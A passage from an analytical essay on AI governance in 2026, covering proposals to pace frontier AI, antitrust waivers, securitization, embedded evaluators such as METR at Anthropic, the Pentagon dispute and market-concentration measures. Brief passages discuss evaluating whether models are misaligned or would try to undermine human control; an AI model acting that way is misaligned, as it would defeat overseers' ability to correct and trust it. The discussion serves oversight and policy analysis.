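Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, rejects the idea that the companies need special treatment. In an opinion piece, which she discussed in the interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026), she argued that the government already has enough laws to restrain the AI giants and should use them. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she describes self-regulation by big technology companies as "a proven failure". She also calls on Congress to help regulate AI, so she evidently doesn't think existing laws make new ones unnecessary.

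In a second essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's. He says he believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He cites Khan's point that the FTC could do much more to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering.

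Unlike a waiver, tougher enforcement would make racing more expensive without requiring rivals to cooperate. In the game, a company that expected to pay at least 5 in fines and damages for racing recklessly would earn no more than 4 by racing alone, so it would slow down if its rival did. If the rival raced, the company would still slow down, because it would get 1 for slowing and −1 for racing. But this works only if the company expects that a court will catch it and can make it pay. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Existing law is therefore better suited to the harms AI does now than to the one Amodei says he fears most.

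### Can one company slow down alone?

The main argument for letting rivals coordinate is that none of them can safely slow down alone. In the game, a company that slows down alone falls from 4 to 1 while its rival rises to 9. Felstead quotes a June essay in which Anthropic says that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. He adds that no company paused after the 2023 open letter. A pause by the most careful company could even make the world less safe.

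On 30 November Amodei tested the argument to some extent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several steps that Anthropic would take by itself. In Parekh's summary, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to think these steps would ruin the company.

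The steps may have been affordable because they are small. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far a waiting period would push back two milestones if companies kept to it from now on:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
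|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates it. If he is even roughly right, a company can slow down a little by itself but can't gain anywhere near the extra year or two that Amodei wants. That supports the case for coordination, but it also means that Anthropic's steps are only modest evidence that it is willing to give up profit.

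The same problem exists between countries, because American companies that slow down together could lose their lead to China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. But Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

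### From an agreement towards a law

Amodei's second essay relies more on legislation than the first. In September, the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law made that difficult. By November, he described this step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on the five measures he repeated in December, which range from risk assessments to limits on progress. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

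*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage in which Amodei says that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. These proposals are very different from the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in the autumn.

A law would remove most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also move the decision about pace from executives to officials who answer to elected politicians. Companies would still profit from slowing down, because two that slow down under a law earn the same 6 as two that slow down under an agreement. But the waiting period would be an odd rule for a market leader to choose if it only wanted to protect its lead, because it would delay the company with the best new model while competitors further back used the time to catch up.

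By early December there was still no binding limit on pace. Anthropic's steps are voluntary, and Amodei calls them experiments. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it. That is a strong reason not to grant a waiver yet, because if companies could coordinate before pacing was defined, they would be left to define it themselves.

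### Safeguards against collusion

Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He argues for a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. Four such conditions would answer a good part of the critics' case:

- Government officials attend every meeting. Amodei's version asks only for their permission, so it is weaker on this point.
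- The companies publish minutes. They might have to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but an official could decide which ones.
- Nobody discusses prices, customers, wages or product plans beyond what the safety measure requires.
- The permission expires after a fixed period unless the government renews it in public.

Under the US Defense Production Act, companies that make a voluntary agreement at the government's request can already use it as a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Officials chair the meetings, antitrust enforcers attend, and a full transcript is kept. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress designed the procedure to increase supplies, so an agreement to slow AI development would probably need a new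 law.

These conditions would make it hard for companies to use a safety meeting to fix prices. The companies could still profit from the slowdown itself, since in the game both gain without discussing prices. A government that wanted to be sure the agreement improved safety would also have to tax some of that gain or require the companies to spend the savings on safety research.

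## Who gains authority when AI is called an extinction threat

An antitrust waiver would be an exception to ordinary law, and exceptions are easier to grant when people believe survival is at stake. Political scientists have a theory of how leaders win special powers this way. Judged by that theory, extinction warnings have made AI a major political issue but have not led governments to set ordinary rules aside. The American government did take some extraordinary steps in 2026, but it cited cyberattacks and military needs, and the steps mostly increased its own authority, to Anthropic's disadvantage.

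### From a warning to emergency powers

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter through persuasion, a process they called securitization. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the nation, and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply, for example by governing in secret, conscripting citizens or limiting rights. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue. Even a frightening issue remains ordinary politics if politicians debate it and legislate on it in the usual way.

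The threat may be real. A government goes through the same steps when it conscripts soldiers to resist an actual invasion. Buzan and colleagues generally preferred ordinary politics, because leaders escape scrutiny in an emergency, but they accepted that an emergency response is sometimes right. Their theory can help explain how a warning shifts power, but it can't settle whether people should believe the warning.

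The warnings about AI meet the first condition, a declaration by someone with authority, because chief executives and Turing Award winners compared AI with nuclear war in a 2023 statement. Buzan and colleagues thought such declarations were most persuasive when they also described a point of no return and a way out. The statement offered no way out beyond making the risk a "global priority", but Amodei's plan for pacing AI offers one.

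The second condition, acceptance by an audience, is only partly met. The magazine New Humanist reports that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% to 17% between 2022 and 2023. But voters can't grant emergency powers, and the officials who can are divided. On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators who chose that title were already treating AI as a security matter. Two weeks earlier, though, the chair of the FTC had responded with open suspicion to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

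The third condition, measures outside normal politics, has the least evidence. California and New York passed their safety laws through the usual hearings, amendments and lobbying, and Newsom vetoed the stricter bill. The White House Accord is voluntary. By early December 2026, Congress had not granted a waiver for a coordinated slowdown, and no government had seized a data centre or banned large training runs by decree to prevent extinction. The warnings may still lead to such measures, but so far have mostly led to legislation and argument.

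### Thiel's fear of a world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, thinks emergency measures against a threat could do more harm than the threat itself. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he suggested that a modern Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. He argues, roughly, that if anyone, anywhere could build a technology that ends the world, only a world government could stop them all. In his account, that government would have no rival to restrain it and no neighbour to which its subjects could flee.

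In 2024, researchers from universities, industry and civil society discussed "compute governance", an international system for monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models. According to New Humanist, Thiel derided the proposal as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end up monitoring every keystroke on every computer. The researchers had themselves warned that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

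However, inspectors could monitor large training runs without watching keystrokes. A home computer that performs 10 trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors could ignore home computers and watch a limited number of large data centres. Nuclear inspectors already monitor uranium in well over a hundred countries without governing those countries.

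The nuclear comparison also supports Thiel's argument, because inspections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Someone who believes that a single failure means extinction will want to close every gap, which requires more and more control. Monitoring would also have to spread to smaller computers if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. A limited system could grow into the one Thiel fears in this way, but many governments would have to make many further decisions, and any of them could refuse.

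Leaving AI unregulated could produce a tyranny too. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* quotes Amodei's argument that autocrats today are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. Douthat made a related point when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist would be glad to have Palantir's products. Thiel's investments in AI give him a reason to oppose regulation, but neither his argument nor Amodei's depends on their motives.

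New Humanist recommends that laws about superintelligence be debated in public, limited in scope, open to challenge in court and reversible. It thinks the EU's AI Act meets most of these standards, but notes that the Act requires regular reviews and has no expiry date. An expiry date would be a good answer to Thiel, because a government that wanted to keep its emergency powers would have to win the argument for them again.

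### Who counts as an expert

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published an article in *Science* calling for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". New Humanist objects that acting swiftly leaves little time for public debate. The proposal also leaves open which experts would staff the agencies.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos, each of which favours a different group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wants internationally coordinated control. Andreessen thinks entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress and regulators obstruct it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants marginalised communities to help decide which systems people build at all. The paper argues that believers in existential risk favour government by experts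 and sideline democratic debate. It analyses only one text from each camp, so the comparison is better evidence of what campaigners want than of what officials have done. The comparison also suggests that Andreessen's optimism rules out as many policies as fear of extinction does.

People usually earn authority by being right where others can check. Bridge engineers, for example, can point to bridges that are still standing. Nobody who warns of extinction or dismisses it has a record like that, and knowing how to train a model is different from knowing what it might do to a society. Cotra, who works with METR, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. The scientific achievements of Hinton, who warns of the danger, and LeCun,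 who dismisses it, don't show that either can predict what superintelligence would do.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice which evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to AI companies. She wants people outside the industry involved partly because they could suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but would gain less than a company's employees from faster AI development. If evaluators followed this advice, experts would have less authority based on trust.

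### Money, fellowships and seats at the table

The people who fear extinction have built an unusually well-funded network. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the main funder of non-profit work on AI. Its principal funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. A donor who gives out of fear of AI may therefore also profit if Anthropic, the most safety-minded company, does well.

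Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a way for a billionaire's foundation to steer lawmakers towards distant dangers. The arrangement gives a private donor influence over who advises Congress, but the placements alone don't show what the fellows recommended or whether anyone took their advice.

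In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The chief executives of Microsoft and Nvidia publicly played down the danger.

Both sides have also had people inside the executive branch. In 2024, the Biden administration appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. President Trump then gave senior posts to David Sacks; Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm. In 2025, his administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. Investors who were sceptical of AI regulation got jobs more senior than any fellow's, and the safety network could not prevent this because the change came from an election.

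Company leaders get invited to important meetings whether or not they have warned of extinction. When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed forum on AI in September 2023, his guests included Altman and Musk, who had warned of extinction, and Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang, who hadn't. Representatives of unions and civil rights groups also came, but the executives got most of the attention. Before the British government's AI safety summit that November, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit is better evidence than Schumer's forum that extinction warnings concentrate power, because fear of catastrophe shaped its agenda and its guest list leaned towards companies and governments.

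In politics, the sceptics had more money for much of the period. Platformer reported in February 2026 that super PACs concerned with AI regulation had raised $265 million for the midterms, and that the groups opposed to regulation had raised far more than those in favour. Groups favouring regulation then outspent them in the general election. According to New Humanist, two lobbying watchdogs found in 2025 that industry pressure had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is hard to argue from this evidence that extinction warnings gave one side exclusive political access.

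### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to limit the companies' power by letting outsiders see inside them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got access, along with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

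Karpf had already argued in September that such evaluators would not stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar sums, he reasons, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much as company employees doing the same work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for the better-paid jobs, which gives them a reason not to offend the company. He thinks the arrangement resembles the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

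Payment from AI companies is a smaller problem than Karpf suggests. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, whereas METR accepts no cash from AI companies. Even industry money need not ruin an evaluator's independence. American national banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their supervisor.

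Karpf's strongest objection is that AI evaluators lack the legal power of bank supervisors, who can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose huge fines. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, and it can change the commitments that evaluators are supposed to verify. Platformer reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a firm promise not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. An evaluator who checks only a company's current promises can report that it has kept them all, even after it has dropped the most important one. The law Amodei proposed in November would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would answer much of this objection if an agency, rather than the company, chose them.

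Gyges makes the charge against METR itself. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can ask it to leave if METR offends it. AI companies also give METR free use of models that would otherwise be very expensive. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

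METR's published work is the best evidence of how much these ties matter. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave little credit to its safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR would be very unlikely to criticize Anthropic this strongly if it were afraid of losing its access.

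The review is weaker evidence about embedded evaluators, because METR had agreed to write it before the new arrangement. The reviewers saw only an internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, but it didn't remove anything. That is to Anthropic's credit, but METR had also agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR declared a valuable new model unsafe just before its release.

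METR's work in November depended more on information from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on training and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which redactions rarely affected the evidence that mattered. Secrecy seems to have become a bigger problem once METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models, which is what competitors most want to know.

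Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other details that bear on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving its models before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The offer suggests that the revolving door Karpf describes does exist. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

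Anthropic still gained from the assessment, because it can now say that independent experts have examined its work, while people outside have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. But METR disclosed the redactions, the dropped check and the job offer, all of which a captured evaluator would have had reason to hide. Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. METR does provide a source of information that the company doesn't fully control, which is useful as long as people don't mistake it for regulation.

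### Companies or the state?

In 2026, alarm about AI gave the American government a reason to control technology leaders, which complicates the accusation that such alarm benefits them. Anthropic decided in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and within weeks the White House asked the company not to give the model to any more organisations. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials were apparently worried that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

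No law gave the White House this authority, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". This comes closer to securitization than anything else in the record, because officials responded to a threat by going around the normal legal process. But the threat was cyberattacks, not extinction, and Anthropic lost control. The organisations that already had Mythos also benefited, since their competitors had to wait longer. The export controls that interrupted access to Anthropic's newer models in June did have a legal basis.

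The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is less about extinction warnings than about who controls a powerful technology. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was then the only AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. It refused to allow its Claude models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept "all lawful use" of the models. Otherwise, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies linked to hostile governments. Platformer calls the two threats incoherent, and they do contradict each other, because one treats Claude as indispensable and the other treats it as too dangerous to buy. Platformer's author discloses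 that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about democracy. An official told CNN that the Pentagon is responsible for deciding what is legal. People who object to unelected technology leaders also have reason to be uneasy when one of them sets limits on an elected government. But Platformer points out that Congress has passed no law on autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" would have permitted almost anything. Hegseth was asking Anthropic to trust the executive branch where lawmakers had set few limits. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all reportedly accepted his terms, which suggests one company's refusal does little to restrain a government with other suppliers.

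Amodei later listed this clash among the decisions that had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety, along with its safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The Pentagon carried out the second threat, and courts have disagreed about whether it legally could. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by 2–1, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court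 to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs that ability to add a safeguard or shut down a dangerous model, and SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to be able to shut theirs down. If other courts follow this reasoning, the government could penalise a company for keeping the kind of control that safety laws require.

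## How concentration of power in AI is measured

In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but by the end of October the company was bringing in revenue about nine times as fast as at the start of the year. It had lost one kind of power and gained another, and no single number measures both. Economists have good measures of market concentration, but the results differ a lot between the chips, cloud computing, models and applications that make up the AI business, and the measures leave out much of what critics mean by power.

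### Shares, ratios and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A company's market share is its percentage of the sales, usage or capacity in a market. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few companies, usually four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of every company's share. If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. When the U.S. Department of Justice reviews mergers, it treats a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold comes from guidelines issued in 2023, which the Trump administration has kept, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

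Squaring the shares gives the biggest companies extra weight. Four companies with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have the same four-firm ratio (100%) as the companies above, but their index is 9,412. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, so a market with an index of 3,000 is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized companies.

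A high concentration score doesn't prove that anyone has market power, meaning the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. The score also depends on how an economist defines the market, which matters a great deal in AI.

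### Chips and the machines that make them

Akimitsu calculated the index for several layers of the AI business, using figures available in July 2026. Where a source grouped small companies together, he left out the squares of their shares, so his scores are minimums. He gives only the leading company's share for accelerators, the chips that do AI's calculations, so their minimum in the table is the square of that share.

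| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | At least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Usage of frontier models | Top company, 19% | 1,149 |

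Concentration is therefore far higher in hardware supply than among the companies that critics usually accuse. Production of some raw materials is even more concentrated, though by country rather than by company. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips are counted. *Who owns the world’s compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Those chips would make up nearly a fifth of the total, so Nvidia could not have 86% of it. The 86% figure probably leaves out most of the chips that companies design for their own use. Nvidia also has powerful customers. Its four or five largest buyers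 accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Who owns the computing power

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Google has 25% and the other four share the remaining 46% equally, the five add about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Any other split of that 46% would add more. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

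OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half, and much of the rest went to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. This could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their supply grew a third faster than the world's each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because such growth would soon be limited by how many chips the world can make and pay for.

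Cloud computing, which includes far more than AI, scores 1,410 worldwide. But companies don't always buy from a worldwide market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of what British customers spend on cloud infrastructure. Two shares of 30% add up to 1,800 points, so the British market reaches the American threshold even without counting Google.

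### How concentrated are the model developers?

The answer depends on whose customers one counts. The last two scores below are minimums calculated from the shares that two investment firms published.

| Source | What it counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu, July 2026 | Usage through OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 |
| Du, early 2026 | Sales of access to models | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
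| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Usage by businesses | Anthropic, 32% | At least 2,131 |
| a16z, after May 2025 | Spending by businesses | OpenAI, about 56% | At least 3,136 |

OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so its customers are unusually willing to change models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, but Menlo Ventures (2025) found that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had only 1% of business usage a year earlier. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, found Anthropic in the lead, while Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found OpenAI in the lead. Both results could be honest, since one firm measured usage and the other spending, but critics and defenders of the companies can each cite figures that support their view.

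It is easier to show that concentration has fallen than to say how high it is now. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the top four companies' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" now, but he uses an older American threshold of 2,500, and under the current guidelines the market is still highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures found a similar decline in OpenAI's share of business usage, from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025.

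Revenue comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the accounting method, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's as $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic has 62% of the two companies' combined revenue if each company's own method is used, and 54% if Anthropic's method is used for both.

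Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If that growth continues, an index based on revenue could rise even while usage on OpenRouter stays widely spread.

Measured concentration is higher when developers are grouped by country instead of by company. Akimitsu finds that the index for organisations producing frontier models was only about 490 in 2025. By nationality, the index for the same kind of data was about 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

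No comparable index exists for applications, the products built on top of models. They seem to be the most open part of the industry. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported in December that more than half of business spending on AI went to applications, and that at least 50 AI products had annual revenue above $100 million. But many of these products depend on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so their sellers still rely on a few suppliers even in a crowded market.

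### When suppliers own part of their customers

Market shares are calculated as if Google and Anthropic were only competitors, but Google also rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of it. If Google fully controlled Anthropic, the 32% and 20% shares that Menlo reports for the two companies would count as a single share of 52%, and the index would rise by 1,280 points, to at least 3,411. The actual relationship is somewhere between full independence and full control, and the standard index doesn't account for partial control.

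Staff at the FTC examined three such partnerships in January 2025: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers or part of their revenue, along with varying consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The FTC's staff warned that the deals could make it costly for a developer to switch cloud provider, give the cloud companies sensitive information, and make it harder for other start-ups to get computing power and engineers. They had not proved that these harms had occurred.

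The British authority looked at whether the partnerships counted as mergers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no merger to investigate. It had dropped its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. A supplier can therefore have a lot of influence over a developer without triggering the rules meant to prevent concentration.

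For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network includes about 9,700 organisations. It can reveal circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second invests in a third, and the third invests in the first. This can make all three look more valuable than they are. The network omits private deals, and it is most detailed around the large model developers because the search began with them.

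### What prices show

Companies with a lot of market power should be able to keep prices up as costs fall, but sellers of the cheapest models can't. Du estimates that the price of using the least expensive models halved about every 1.1 years, and that of mid-priced models about every 1.55 years. Prices of the most capable models showed almost no trend, and in July 2026 they still varied widely. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook thinks buyers will pay extra for a model that reliably finishes the job, because a cheap one that fails repeatedly can cost more per task.

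High prices for the top models could reflect market power, high costs or better quality. Du favours market power as the explanation for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for one of these in late 2024, and DeepSeek then offered a competing model for $0.55. He argues that nobody could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's price is good evidence that competition can bring prices down quickly, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's profit margin, because DeepSeek's design activated only a small part of the model at a time and so used less computing power.

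By contrast, Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and suspects that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the main reason. Some of the money customers pay for models therefore goes to the owners of scarce chips.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, because customers can run them instead. This limit is weaker when the best open-weight model lags further behind the best closed one.

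| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 16 October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, best open-weight model (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | About 6 months |

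The first three estimates appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research. Epoch AI uses its own index, while Raschka, an AI researcher, used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Because these measures differ, the table doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since May.

The shorter the lag between closed and open-weight models, the less a closed model's owner can charge. Suppose a closed model does a task worth $100 to a customer. An open-weight model three months behind produces a result worth $90 and costs $10 to run. The customer comes out $80 ahead with the open-weight model, so they won't pay more than $20 for the closed one. If the open-weight model were so far behind that its result was worth only $60, the customer would pay up to $50 for the closed one. With no alternative, the closed model's owner could charge nearly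 $100.

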